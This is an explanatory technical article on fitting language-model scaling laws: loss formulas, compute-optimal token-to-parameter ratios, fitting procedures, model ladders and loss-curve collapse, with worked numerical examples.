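# Fitting Scaling Laws Across Model Families: How Fitted Curves Transfer and How the Token-to-Parameter Ratio Shapes the Fit

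## Scaling laws, model families and the token-to-parameter ratio

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a language model's performance from its size and the amount of text it is trained on. Researchers fit the formula to many small, cheap training runs, then use it to forecast the result of a large, expensive one. A developer can usually afford to train its largest model only once, so it has to choose the model's size and the amount of text in advance. Much of the debate about scaling laws concerns the ratio between those two quantities, and whether a formula that fits one group of models also holds for another.

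### Loss, size, tokens and compute

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, on general text. Given a passage, the model outputs a probability for every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The loss, called cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over many tokens. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A loss of 2.5 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e^−2.5, or about 8%, on the correct token. A lower loss is better, but it can't reach zero because most passages have more than one plausible continuation.

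Scaling laws relate the loss to three quantities. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. D is the number of training tokens. C is the training compute, counted in arithmetic operations and usually estimated as C ≈ 6ND. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) derives this estimate for the transformer, the network design behind nearly all current language models. Running the network forward over one token takes about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N operations. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust each parameter, takes about twice as many, or 4N. The total is about 6N operations per token and 6ND for the whole run.

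The 6ND estimate leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the passage. This hardly matters for ordinary lengths. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, counted the operations in detail for six models between 73 million and 6.8 billion parameters, and their totals were all within 10% of 6ND. Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) caution in *(Mis)Fitting*, a survey of 51 scaling-law papers, that the omission may matter a good deal for models that handle passages of 128,000 tokens or more.

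### Two formulas for the loss

The formula of Kaplan and colleagues is

L = [(N_c/N)^(α_N/α_D) + D_c/D]^α_D

Here α_N ≈ 0.076 and α_D ≈ 0.095 are exponents that set how fast the loss falls, while N_c and D_c are constants that set the scale and depend on the tokenization. The formula reduces to a power law in model size, (N_c/N)^α_N, when data is unlimited, and to a power law in dataset size, (D_c/D)^α_D, when model size is unlimited. D is the size of the dataset, which training may go through several times, stopping when the loss on unseen text no longer improves.

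This is a coupled law, meaning that the benefit of more data depends on the size of the model. With the published constants, doubling the dataset from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the predicted loss by about 0.012 nats for a model with 100 million parameters and by about 0.048 nats, four times as much, for a model with 1 billion.

Hoffmann and colleagues proposed the additive law, also known as the Chinchilla form after the model they built with it:

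L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with unlimited parameters and data because the text itself is unpredictable. A/N^α is the size term, the extra loss from having only N parameters. B/D^β is the data term, the extra loss from training on only D tokens. Together they make up the reducible loss. The exponents α and β set how quickly each term shrinks as N and D grow. For example, doubling N multiplies the size term by 2^−α, which is about 0.78 when α is 0.35. A and B scale the two terms, but a value of A means little without its α because the size term depends on both.

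Hoffmann and colleagues justified this additive form by splitting the loss into the unpredictability of text, the gap between that floor and the best possible transformer of size N, and the gap between that best transformer and the one that a single pass over D tokens produces. The last gap could also depend on N, but they assumed it did not, citing theory in which the speed of convergence does not depend on the number of dimensions. If the assumption holds, going from 10 to 20 billion tokens lowers the loss by the same number of nats for a small model as for a large one, which contradicts the Kaplan formula.

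The Kaplan formula also has no irreducible loss. Taken literally, it predicts that the loss falls to zero, though Kaplan and colleagues noted that performance must flatten out before then. This is one reason most later work starts from the additive law. Some recent papers couple the two terms again by raising their sum to another fitted power.

### Model families

A formula in N and D alone can hold only if everything else is fixed. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) therefore defines a model family as a set of models that share an architecture, training text and training procedure, and differ only in size and number of training tokens. Width, depth and number of attention heads may change, but only according to a fixed rule for making the model bigger. The five coefficients of the additive law absorb the effects of the architecture, training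 text and training procedure, so changing any of these may in principle require five new coefficients.

Two model families, OLMo and LLaMA, are common in these tests. The Allen Institute for AI publishes OLMo's training text, code and logs along with the finished models, so anyone with enough hardware can train smaller versions by the same recipe. Meta, which began the LLaMA series in 2023, published the design and let others download the parameters, but did not release the training text. A "LLaMA" family in a scaling study is therefore often a set of models that the researchers trained themselves, using LLaMA's architecture and other data. Volkova, Safaryan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Towards Robust Scaling Laws for Optimizers*, which uses both LLaMA-style and OLMo-2 models. *Universal scaling law* (2026) also tests LLaMA-3-style models. The two families have become standard mostly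 because they are available. The leading closed models also have scaling laws, but outsiders cannot rerun the experiments behind them.

### How a fit is made

Fitting a scaling law starts with a grid of training runs that covers several model sizes and several token counts for each. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, trained versions of the Olmo 3 architecture at seven sizes from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and measured each one at 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 tokens per parameter. This would normally take 35 separate runs, but they needed only seven. They trained each size once, for the longest duration, and at each of the five token counts they branched off a copy and lowered its learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) to zero over a short final stretch. Without that final stretch, the measured loss would be too high for a run of that length. Grids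 are often small. Li and colleagues found that most papers that reported their number of data points used fewer than 50 per law, and that only 13 of the 51 papers trained any model above 2 billion parameters.

The next choice is what to minimize. Choshen and colleagues used the simplest option, least squares, which finds the five coefficients that minimize the sum of squared differences between predicted and measured loss. Hoffmann and colleagues introduced the more common method. They compared the logarithms of the two losses, so that a 1% error counts the same at a loss of 4 as at a loss of 2. They also replaced the square with the Huber loss, which is quadratic for small errors and linear for larger ones, so a few unusual runs have less influence on the curve. They set the threshold between small and large errors at 0.001 in the logarithm, or about 0.1% of the loss. They found that a higher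 threshold made the curve overfit the smallest runs and predict the large ones badly.

Minimizing this function is hard because it has many local dips where a search can get stuck. The usual remedy is to start searches from a grid of points and keep the best result. The 2022 procedure uses five starting values for each exponent, five for E and six each for A and B, which makes 4,500 searches. Even so, Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) show in *Ambiguous Fits* that very different coefficients can match the same runs almost equally well. The risk of this is greater when the runs cover too few token-to-parameter ratios. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) checked 24 published designs for this gap in coverage.

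A scaling law is best tested on a run that was not used to fit it. Choshen and colleagues hold out the largest model of each family and measure the prediction error as a percentage of that model's loss. They consider about 4% the best one can usually expect, since changing the random initialization alone can change the loss by up to 3.5%. Merrill and colleagues had smaller errors. Their law, fitted on models of up to 1 billion parameters, predicted a loss of 2.16 for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, which reached 2.17. For the 32-billion-parameter version it predicted 2.05 against a measured 2.02, an error of 1.69%.

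However, a scaling law's error looks misleadingly small as a percentage of the total loss. Most of that loss is irreducible, and predicting the irreducible part is little evidence for the formula, because every large model in the family has a loss close to it. In the Olmo 3 fit, the irreducible loss E is 1.65 nats, so the 32-billion-parameter model has only about 0.37 nats of reducible loss, and the error of 0.034 nats is about 9% of that.

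### The compute-optimal ratio

A developer can use a fitted scaling law to work out how to divide a fixed compute budget between a larger model and more training text. The compute-optimal ratio is the number of training tokens per parameter, D/N, that gives the lowest loss for a given amount of compute C.

Since C = 6ND, fixing C makes D equal to C/(6N), and the additive law becomes a function of N alone:

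L(N) = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

A larger N shrinks the size term and, because fewer tokens are left in the budget, swells the data term. At the lowest point the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−αA/N^(α+1) + βB(6/C)^β N^(β−1) = 0

Multiplying through by N and putting D back in gives the condition

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

Making the model 1% larger reduces the size term by about α percent. At fixed compute, this also means training on about 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β percent. At the optimum, the absolute changes in the two terms cancel, so no small trade between model size and tokens lowers the loss.

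Solving the condition for the ratio gives

D/N = (βB/αA)^(1/β) × N^(α/β − 1)

The best ratio depends on model size only through the last factor. If α equals β, that factor's exponent is zero and the best ratio is (B/A)^(1/β) for a model of any size. If α and β are close, the ratio changes slowly with model size. If α is clearly larger than β, larger models need more tokens per parameter.

In 2022, the idea of a constant token-to-parameter ratio went against accepted advice. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended using extra compute mostly to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they advised training a model about 5.5 times larger on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers followed this advice, and GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, was trained on about 1.7 tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and concluded that model size and tokens should grow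 in equal proportion. They attributed the disagreement partly to the learning-rate schedule, because Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for all runs and measured losses partway through, which made shorter training look worse than it was.

They estimated the optimum in three ways. For the envelope method, they trained each model size for four different durations and noted which run had the lowest loss at every level of compute. For the isoFLOP method, they fixed nine compute budgets, varied the model size within each, and took the minimum of the resulting loss curve. For the parametric method, they fitted the additive law and used the formula above. The envelope and isoFLOP methods both gave roughly 20 tokens per parameter, but the parametric fit gave a different ratio.

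| Model size (parameters) | Envelope | IsoFLOP | Additive fit, 2022 | Re-fit by Besiroglu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 | 20 | 27 | 23 |
| 10 billion | 21 | 22 | 41 | 20 |
| 67 billion | 22 | 25 | 61 | 18 |
| 1 trillion | 21 | 27 | 94 | 16 |

The last column of the table comes from putting re-fitted coefficients into the formula for D/N. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, did not have the original data, so they recovered 245 of the runs from the colors of the dots in a published figure. They excluded five with almost no tokens per parameter and fitted the additive law to the other 240. Their coefficients, with the original values in parentheses, were E = 1.8172 (1.6934), A = 482.01 (406.4), α = 0.3478 (0.3392), B = 2085.43 (410.7) and β = 0.3658 (0.2849). The main difference is in β, which is now close to α, so the drift in the ratio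 nearly disappears. The original team confirmed that the coefficients differed because their code had averaged the errors over runs instead of summing them, which made the search stop before it reached the best fit.

So the figure of 20 held up, with better support than it had at first. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) later found three inconsistent ways of counting the Chinchilla models' parameters, up to 15.2% apart, and the optimum stayed near 20 under all of them. But for runs of 10^26 operations or more, Besiroglu and colleagues could only narrow the optimum to between 4 and 40.

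Hoffmann and colleagues also tested the advice directly. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. With about the same compute, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0%.

It is an open question whether α and β are nearly equal in general or only in one model family. Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that both exponents are one third for any current language model. They attribute the data exponent to the softmax, the step that turns a network's raw scores into probabilities, and the size exponent to the network's geometry. The loss has one penalty inversely proportional to width and another inversely proportional to depth. Since the parameter count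 N grows as width squared times depth, both penalties shrink as 1/N^(1/3) at the best proportions. If so, the compute-optimal ratio is (c_D/c_N)^3, where the coefficients c_D and c_N correspond to B and A. This ratio does not change with scale, though it may differ between families.

The re-fitted Chinchilla exponents are close to one third. For Olmo 3, Merrill and colleagues obtained α = 0.25 and β = 0.21, with a 95% interval for β of 0.15 to 0.30, which excludes one third. The optimal token-to-parameter ratio is nearly constant whenever the two exponents are close to each other, as they are here. But the Olmo 3 fit gives an optimum of about 6 tokens per parameter for a budget of 10^20 operations and about 9 for 10^22, well below the 20 found for Chinchilla. The optimal ratio can therefore differ between model families even when their scaling laws have the same form.

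### One billion parameters, twenty billion tokens

Take a model with N = 10^9 and D = 2 × 10^10, and the coefficients of the re-fit. The size term is 482.01 divided by (10^9)^0.3478, which is about 1,350, giving 0.357. The data term is 2085.43 divided by (2 × 10^10)^0.3658, which is about 5,863, giving 0.356. Adding the irreducible loss,

L ≈ 1.817 + 0.357 + 0.356 ≈ 2.53 nats

The run takes 6 × 10^9 × 2 × 10^10 = 1.2 × 10^20 operations. The optimality condition nearly holds, with αA/N^α at 0.124 and βB/D^β at 0.130. The data term is slightly larger, so the exact optimum for this budget has somewhat more tokens and fewer parameters, at about 23 tokens per parameter. Using that optimum would lower the loss by about 0.0002 nats, which is too small to measure.

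Larger moves cost surprisingly little too. Here is the same compute spent in three ways:

| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Size term | Data term | Predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 40 billion | 80 | 0.455 | 0.276 | 2.548 |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 20 | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.530 |
| 2 billion | 10 billion | 5 | 0.281 | 0.458 | 2.556 |

A fourfold error in the token-to-parameter ratio raises the loss by 0.018 or 0.026 nats, depending on the direction, which is at most about 1%. That is less than the largest differences Choshen and colleagues report between restarts of the same model. The loss changes little near the optimal ratio, which helps explain why careful groups can still disagree about what that ratio is.

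Because the loss is so flat near the optimum, developers can also deliberately depart from it with little increase in loss. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that a ratio near 20 is best only for minimizing loss on a fixed training budget. Most developers also care what the model costs to run. If the budget in the example grows tenfold, the re-fitted law puts the optimum at about 3 billion parameters and 66 billion tokens, with a loss of 2.29. Keeping the model at 1 billion parameters and training it on 200 billion tokens gives a loss of 2.33, which is 0.04 nats higher, but the model is a third of the size and cheaper to run. This practice, called over-training, is now common. The 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3, for example, was trained on 5.9 trillion tokens, about 870 per parameter.

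## Why model sizes are compared at a fixed token-to-parameter ratio

If two models are trained on the same 100 billion tokens, one with 50 million parameters and the other with 1.5 billion, the small model gets 2,000 tokens per parameter and the large one gets about 67. The large model will have the lower loss, but the gap reflects differences in both size and degree of training.

In the re-fitted Chinchilla law, the data term is 0.197 nats for both models, while the size term is 1.012 nats for the small model and 0.310 for the large one. Limited training data therefore accounts for 16% of the small model's reducible loss and 39% of the large model's. If the additive law were exactly right, the data terms would cancel and the loss gap between the models would still measure only the effect of size. Under a coupled law they don't cancel, so the gap also depends on the group's choice of 100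 billion tokens.

Two public suites show the difference in practice. Pythia, from the research group EleutherAI, gave every model size the same 299.9 billion tokens of the Pile, a public text collection. Cerebras-GPT, from the chip company Cerebras, used the same collection but gave every size about 20 tokens per parameter. Dey, Gosal and colleagues (2023), in *Cerebras-GPT*, measured both suites on the same test text:

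| Model | Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Operations | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 2.8 billion | 107 | 6.1 × 10^21 | 1.720 |
| Pythia | 6.9 billion | 43 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 1.626 |
| Pythia | 12 billion | 25 | 2.4 × 10^22 | 1.582 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2.7 billion | 20 | 1.1 × 10^21 | 1.834 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 6.7 billion | 20 | 6.3 × 10^21 | 1.704 |
| Cerebras-GPT | 13 billion | 20 | 2.3 × 10^22 | 1.572 |

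From the smallest model in the table to the largest, the loss falls by 0.138 nats in Pythia, where every model trains on the same text, and by 0.262 in Cerebras-GPT, where larger models also train on more text. The Cerebras-GPT figure is closer to what a developer with a growing budget wants to know.

### One curve in compute

To fix the ratio, researchers train each model of N parameters on D = kN tokens, with the same k for every size. Compute is then C = 6ND = 6kN², so doubling the size quadruples the cost. Turned around, N = (C/6k)^(1/2) and D = (kC/6)^(1/2), and the additive law becomes

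L = E + A(6k/C)^(α/2) + B(6/kC)^(β/2)

Compute is now the only variable. Both exponents are halved because size and tokens each grow only as the square root of compute. If α equals β, the two terms merge:

L = E + G(k) × (6/C)^(α/2), where G(k) = Ak^(α/2) + Bk^(−α/2)

Under the one-curve compute law, every model at ratio k lies on a single curve with three unknowns: the floor E, the height G and the exponent α/2.

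The exponents needn't be exactly equal for this to work. With the re-fitted Chinchilla values of 0.3478 and 0.3658, going from 1 billion to 10 billion parameters at 20 tokens per parameter takes 100 times the compute and lowers the reducible loss from 0.713 to 0.314 nats. A single power law in compute with an exponent of 0.178 passes through both points and differs from the two-term formula by less than 0.0001 nats between them, which is too small for any experiment to detect.

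Other values of k give curves of the same shape at other heights. G is lowest where k^α = B/A, which is the compute-optimal ratio. At r times that ratio, G is higher by a factor of ½(r^(α/2) + r^(−α/2)). With both exponents at one third, the cost of departing from the optimum is:

| Ratio relative to the optimum | Extra reducible loss at equal compute | Extra compute for equal loss |
|---|---|---|
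| 2 times | 0.7% | 4% |
| 5 times | 3.6% | 24% |
| 10 times | 7.5% | 54% |
| 30 times | 17% | 150% |
| 100 times | 31% | 400% |

The same figures apply to ratios that are too low by the same factor. If the optimum is 20 tokens per parameter, the 50-million-parameter model at 2,000 tokens per parameter would be in the last row.

Benchmark scores follow the same pattern. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, trained models of up to 17 billion parameters. At 20 tokens per parameter, the negative logarithm of accuracy Q followed a single power law in compute, −log Q = A/C^α, with no floor because −log Q is 0 at perfect accuracy. They fitted the law on runs of up to 6 × 10^21 operations and predicted accuracy on 12 benchmarks for runs up to 6.7 times larger, with an average error of 2.0 percentage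 points. To cover other ratios, they needed separate terms for parameters N and tokens D. That version had an average relative error of 6.4% on held-out runs, which included all those at their highest ratio, 160.

### Fewer runs and simpler settings

Comparing model sizes at a single ratio takes one run per size instead of one at each of several ratios. This saves an even larger share of the compute than of the runs, because a run's compute is proportional to the ratio k and the runs at the highest ratios use most of the compute in any grid.

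The other practical reason concerns training settings. Weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each update, has to suit the run, or the measured loss will be too high for reasons unrelated to scale. Bergsma, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Power Lines*, trained hundreds of models at ratios from 20 to 1,280 and expressed the setting as a timescale:

τ = b/(ηλD)

b is the batch size (the amount of text per update), η is the learning rate and λ is the weight decay. τ is roughly the fraction of the run over which the final parameters average past updates. The best τ fell roughly as the inverse square root of D/N. This rule also held for larger runs not used in the fit, including a model with 3.3 billion parameters trained at 30 tokens per parameter, which took about 1,000 times the compute of the smallest model.

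So the best τ is the same for every model size at a fixed ratio, and a group can tune it once on a small model and then solve for λ in larger ones. Varying the ratio while keeping the customary weight decay of 0.1 favors some ratios over others. The effect is small but not negligible for a scaling law. For a model of 111 million parameters at 200 tokens per parameter, tuning the weight decay lowered the loss from 2.810 to 2.805, or about 0.2%.

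Bergsma and colleagues found that the best batch size depends on the number of tokens, D, and not on the ratio, growing as about D^0.4. Earlier work, including DeepSeek's, had fitted it to compute, C. At a fixed ratio, D is proportional to the square root of C, so D^0.4 is proportional to C^0.2 and the two rules agree. When the ratio varies, plotting the best batch size against compute on log-log axes gives a separate parallel line for each ratio. Simple rules for training settings therefore work at a fixed ratio, and with suitable settings even the full loss curves of different model sizes coincide after rescaling.

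### Ladders with a single ratio

Researchers call a series of models of increasing size, trained by one recipe, a scaling ladder. Cerebras-GPT is a simple example, with seven sizes from 111 million parameters on 2.2 billion tokens to 13 billion parameters on 257 billion tokens. Dey and colleagues summarized it with one compute law:

L = (C/5.984 × 10^22)^(−0.0737) + 0.5066

A similar law fitted on the models with up to 6.7 billion parameters predicted the loss of the 13-billion-parameter model to within 0.5%. The Pythia models lie above the curve, and the gap grows with their token-to-parameter ratio. It is 0.3% for the largest Pythia model, at 25 tokens per parameter, and about 1.8% for the 2.8-billion-parameter model, at 107.

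DeepSeek fitted a separate scaling law for loss as a function of compute at each token-to-parameter ratio. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) describes and replicates the method, which groups runs with the same D/N and fits L = AC^a + E to each group, where L is loss, C is compute and a is negative. Even if such a law is accurate at its own ratio, it can't show how to divide compute between parameters and tokens, because it has no separate terms for them. According to the paper, leading developers rely almost entirely on compute laws of this kind to forecast their largest runs.

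Microsoft did this at very large scale for MAI-Base-2, published in October 2026. *Universal scaling law* reports that the ladder of models leading up to it had a fixed ratio of 625 tokens per active parameter (one the model uses for a given token), and that its law was L = 0.696 + 0.428 × (C/10^22)^(−0.177).

Doubling the exponents of these two laws gives size exponents of about 0.15 for Cerebras-GPT and 0.35 for Microsoft's ladder. Only the second is near the one third that Liu and Gore predict. Much of the gap may come from the floor, because a loss that flattens out with scale can be fitted with either a high floor or a small exponent. At 10^22 operations, the floor is 31% of the predicted loss in the Cerebras-GPT law and 62% in Microsoft's.

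Some designs hold compute fixed instead. Marin, an open model-building project, trained its Delphi suite at fixed compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 operations. The model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens* describes a model trained on only about one token per parameter, a twentieth of the Chinchilla ratio. Runs like this use a lot of compute and produce poor models, but they measure the loss at ratios that a fixed-ratio ladder doesn't cover.

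### The OLMo ladder

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, wanted to predict the benchmark scores of two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion trained on 5 trillion. They trained models of four sizes (190 million, 370 million, 760 million and 1.3 billion parameters) at 20, 40, 100 and 200 tokens per parameter. The 16 runs took 5.2 × 10^21 operations, less than 1% of the compute used to train the two target models. The four runs at 20 tokens per parameter took one eighteenth of the compute for the 16 runs, and the four at 200 took more than half.

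An additive law in N and D first predicts the task loss, which is the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. An S-shaped curve then converts task loss into accuracy. On four of eight question sets (MMLU, HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa), the predictions for both targets were within about 2 percentage points. The average error over all eight was 3.8 points for the smaller target and 4.2 for the larger, and the error on ARC-Challenge's science questions was more than 10 points.

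They also tried replacing the additive law, which has separate terms for size and data, with a compute law, which ignores the ratio. The compute law fitted the ladder worse on every question set, as one would expect, because runs at four ratios should lie on four curves. Its forecasts were not consistently worse. For the 7-billion-parameter target, its error in task loss was larger on four of the eight question sets, including MMLU (4.3% against 1.3%), but its average error over all eight was lower (4.4% against 5.2%) because it did much better on the two ARC sets.

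Larger models in the ladder reduced the errors more than longer training did, and Bhagia and colleagues recommend spending any extra compute on size.

### DataDecide

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used OLMo's recipe to study how well small experiments can identify the best training text. They trained 14 model sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 data recipes, which are different mixtures and filterings of public text collections. With three random seeds, this made 1,050 models. They used a nominal ratio of 100 tokens per parameter for every model because it is typical of over-trained models. The actual ratio varies by size. The "1B" model has 1.18 billion parameters without embeddings and got 100 billion tokens, or 85 per parameter, and the "750M" model got 110 tokens per parameter.

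With only one ratio, they could first use the three-coefficient compute law L = A/C^α + E and then an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy. For every pair of data recipes, they tested whether forecasts from small models correctly identified the one that scored higher at 1 billion parameters.

The simplest way to compare recipes is to train one small model with each and rank them by score. At 150 million parameters, this ranking ordered about 80% of recipe pairs correctly. None of the eight tested ways of fitting and extrapolating scaling laws did better for the same compute.

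The eight variants differ greatly in how well they predict the accuracy of the 1-billion-parameter models. Five of them, all based on compute laws with two or three coefficients, had average relative errors between 5.6% and 6.5%. Two that predicted accuracy directly from scale had errors of about 43%. The full additive law, with five coefficients, had an error of 230.8% because its size and data terms shrink together at a single token-to-parameter ratio, so the fit cannot separate them.

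Scaling laws may have failed to beat ranking recipes at one size because an error of 6% in a score is enough to put two similar recipes in the wrong order. Ranking at one size avoids that error and goes wrong only when one recipe overtakes another as models grow. Magnusson and colleagues saw frequent crossings in the measured trends but could not easily separate them from noise, since scores from repeated runs of one recipe at 1 billion parameters could have a standard deviation of 2 points. They also note that their results cover only one token-to-parameter ratio.

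### Which parameters to count

The number of tokens per parameter depends on whether the parameter count includes the embeddings, the table that stores a list of numbers for every token in the vocabulary. Some groups include them and others don't. The table is a large part of a small model. The smallest Cerebras-GPT model stores 768 numbers for each of its 50,257 vocabulary tokens, which makes 38.6 million of its 111 million parameters. In the 13-billion-parameter model, the table is about 2% of the total. Counting all parameters, the suite has about 20 tokens per parameter at every size, but without embeddings the ratio falls from about 30 for the smallest model to 20 for the largest. A ratio that is fixed under one count can therefore vary with model size under another. The two counts converge as models grow, and *Universal scaling law* finds that either one works for sufficiently large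 models.

Some layers of a mixture-of-experts model contain many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization* (2026) defines the active parameters as those that one forward pass uses, excluding embeddings, and estimates compute per token as six times that number plus the compute for attention (the step in which tokens exchange information). So the compute formula C = 6kN² holds for these models only if N is the number of active parameters and k is the ratio of tokens to active parameters.

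The token-to-parameter ratio can differ greatly depending on whether it includes all parameters or only active ones. MAI-Base-2 has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active, and Microsoft trained it on 50 trillion tokens. That is about 18 tokens per parameter, slightly below the Chinchilla ratio, or 625 per active parameter, about 31 times the Chinchilla ratio.

A token-to-parameter ratio can stay fixed across model sizes for both active and non-embedding parameters only if the active share is constant. *Universal scaling law* keeps this share at about a quarter by fixing the number of experts and how many of them each token uses, so a ladder with 80 tokens per active parameter also has 20 per non-embedding parameter. If larger models have more experts but use the same number per token, the active share falls as models grow.

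The best ratio also depends on the number of experts. *Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (2025) fits an additive law for each number of experts and finds that, for a given compute budget, a model with more experts should have fewer active parameters and train on more tokens. The figure of 20 tokens per parameter comes from models without experts, so it is a poor guide to the number of tokens per active parameter in a model that has them.

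### Production models far above 20

The OLMo 2 models that Bhagia and colleagues used as targets got about 570 and 380 tokens per parameter. Under the one-curve law with exponents of one third and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, training at 570 takes about 2.4 times the compute that a compute-optimal model would need for the same loss. The usual reason for over-training is to save compute when running the finished model, and *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) includes that compute in the scaling-law calculation. Its experiments also showed no point at which extra text stops helping. The loss of a 150-million-parameter model was still falling at 10,000 tokens per parameter, although each further reduction took exponentially more text.

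Over-training can also save time. The largest batch size that still uses text efficiently grows with the number of training tokens, so a small model trained on a lot of text can use more machines at once. Bergsma and colleagues used large batches to compare 266-million-parameter models trained at 80 tokens per parameter with 610-million-parameter models trained at 20. The smaller, over-trained models needed less compute and less training time.

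A ladder at 20 tokens per parameter therefore takes little compute, but it describes models that few developers intend to release. Microsoft trained its ladder at the final model's ratio, which takes 31 times as much compute as training the same sizes at 20 tokens per parameter. More often, developers train the ladder at low ratios and extrapolate. In *ArchSpace* (2026), a study of model designs, the longest ladder run for a 1-billion-parameter model with the Qwen3.5 architecture had about 10 tokens per parameter, while the full-length run had about 130. The fitted law overestimated the loss of every full-length run, by about 1% on average, though a change in the learning-rate warmup may have contributed. Extrapolating from one ratio to another requires knowing how the height G changes with k, and so requires separate values for A and B, which runs at a single ratio cannot provide.

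## Loss curves of different model sizes at a fixed ratio

A scaling law usually predicts only the loss at the end of a training run. Developers also measure the loss during the run, which gives a curve that falls steeply at first and then flattens. When models of different sizes train at the same token-to-parameter ratio, with suitably scaled settings, a simple rescaling makes their curves coincide, which is called loss-curve collapse. *Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (Qiu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated it in networks of up to about 80 million parameters. *Scaling with Collapse* (Bergsma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a Cerebras study that builds on *Power Lines*, extended it to language models of up to 3.9 billion parameters. *Universal scaling law*, from a team at Meta, then combined it with a compute law to predict the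 loss at every point of a larger run.

### Rescaling the curves

The rescaling starts by replacing the number of tokens with x, the fraction of the run completed, so that every curve extends from 0 to 1. The next step subtracts a constant L₀, the loss offset, which may be an estimate of the irreducible loss. Dividing by the value of this difference at the end of the run then makes every curve end at 1. The result is

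Φ(x) = (L(x) − L₀) / (L(1) − L₀)

A value of 1.2 means that the loss is still 20% further above the offset than it will be at the end.

For example, the re-fitted Chinchilla law can give the loss curves of two models trained at 20 tokens per parameter with a constant learning rate. With a constant rate, a run stopped halfway is the same as a finished run of half the length, so the law for final losses also gives the loss at every earlier point.

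| | 1 billion parameters | 10 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Loss halfway | 2.633 | 2.175 |
| Loss at the end | 2.530 | 2.131 |
| Reducible loss halfway | 0.816 | 0.358 |
| Reducible loss at the end | 0.713 | 0.314 |
| Φ halfway | 1.144 | 1.141 |

The two models' raw losses differ by more than 0.4 nats, but halfway through training each model's reducible loss is about 14% higher than at the end.

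### Why the model size cancels

At fraction x, a model of N parameters has trained on xkN tokens, where k is the ratio for the full run. If α and β have the same value a, its reducible loss under the additive law is N^(−a) × [A + B(kx)^(−a)]. The factor N^(−a) is also in the final loss, so it drops out of the quotient:

Φ(x) = [A + B(kx)^(−a)] / [A + Bk^(−a)]

If the exponents differ, N cancels only when the number of tokens grows as N^(α/β), as it does along the compute-optimal path. Qiu and colleagues proved this for the additive law and showed that any constant multiple of the compute-optimal number of tokens also works, so the loss curves of over-trained models can collapse onto a single curve too.

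Collapse at a fixed ratio is therefore evidence that α and β are close, but it can't easily distinguish close exponents from equal ones. For example, suppose the exponents are 0.25 and 0.21, as for Olmo 3, and one model is trained at its compute-optimal ratio and another 100 times larger at the same ratio. Their normalized curves would differ by about 2% a tenth of the way through training and by less than 1% halfway.

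The formula still contains k, so each ratio has its own curve. With exponents of one third and an optimum of 20 tokens per parameter, Φ takes these values:

| Fraction of run completed | 20 tokens per parameter | 200 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.82 | 2.15 | 1.65 |
| 10% | 1.58 | 1.37 | 1.20 |
| 50% | 1.13 | 1.08 | 1.05 |

An over-trained model makes most of its progress early and then improves slowly, because most of its remaining reducible loss comes from the size term. Bergsma and colleagues saw this in models with 111 million and 610 million parameters, whose loss curves dropped earlier and stayed flat for longer at higher token-to-parameter ratios.

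Developers usually lower the learning rate towards zero during training, which makes the loss drop again near the end, so the curve no longer follows a power law. Qiu and colleagues use a model of noise to explain why the curves for different model sizes still collapse. Each update is partly random because it uses only a small sample of the training text. This noise adds a loss proportional to the current learning rate times the variance of the noise. They found that this variance, divided by the reducible loss, depended on x but hardly at all on model size. Changing the schedule therefore multiplies the reducible loss by the same factor for every size. With one fitted constant, the model predicted their transformers' curves across several schedules, sizes and run lengths.

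### From small networks to language models

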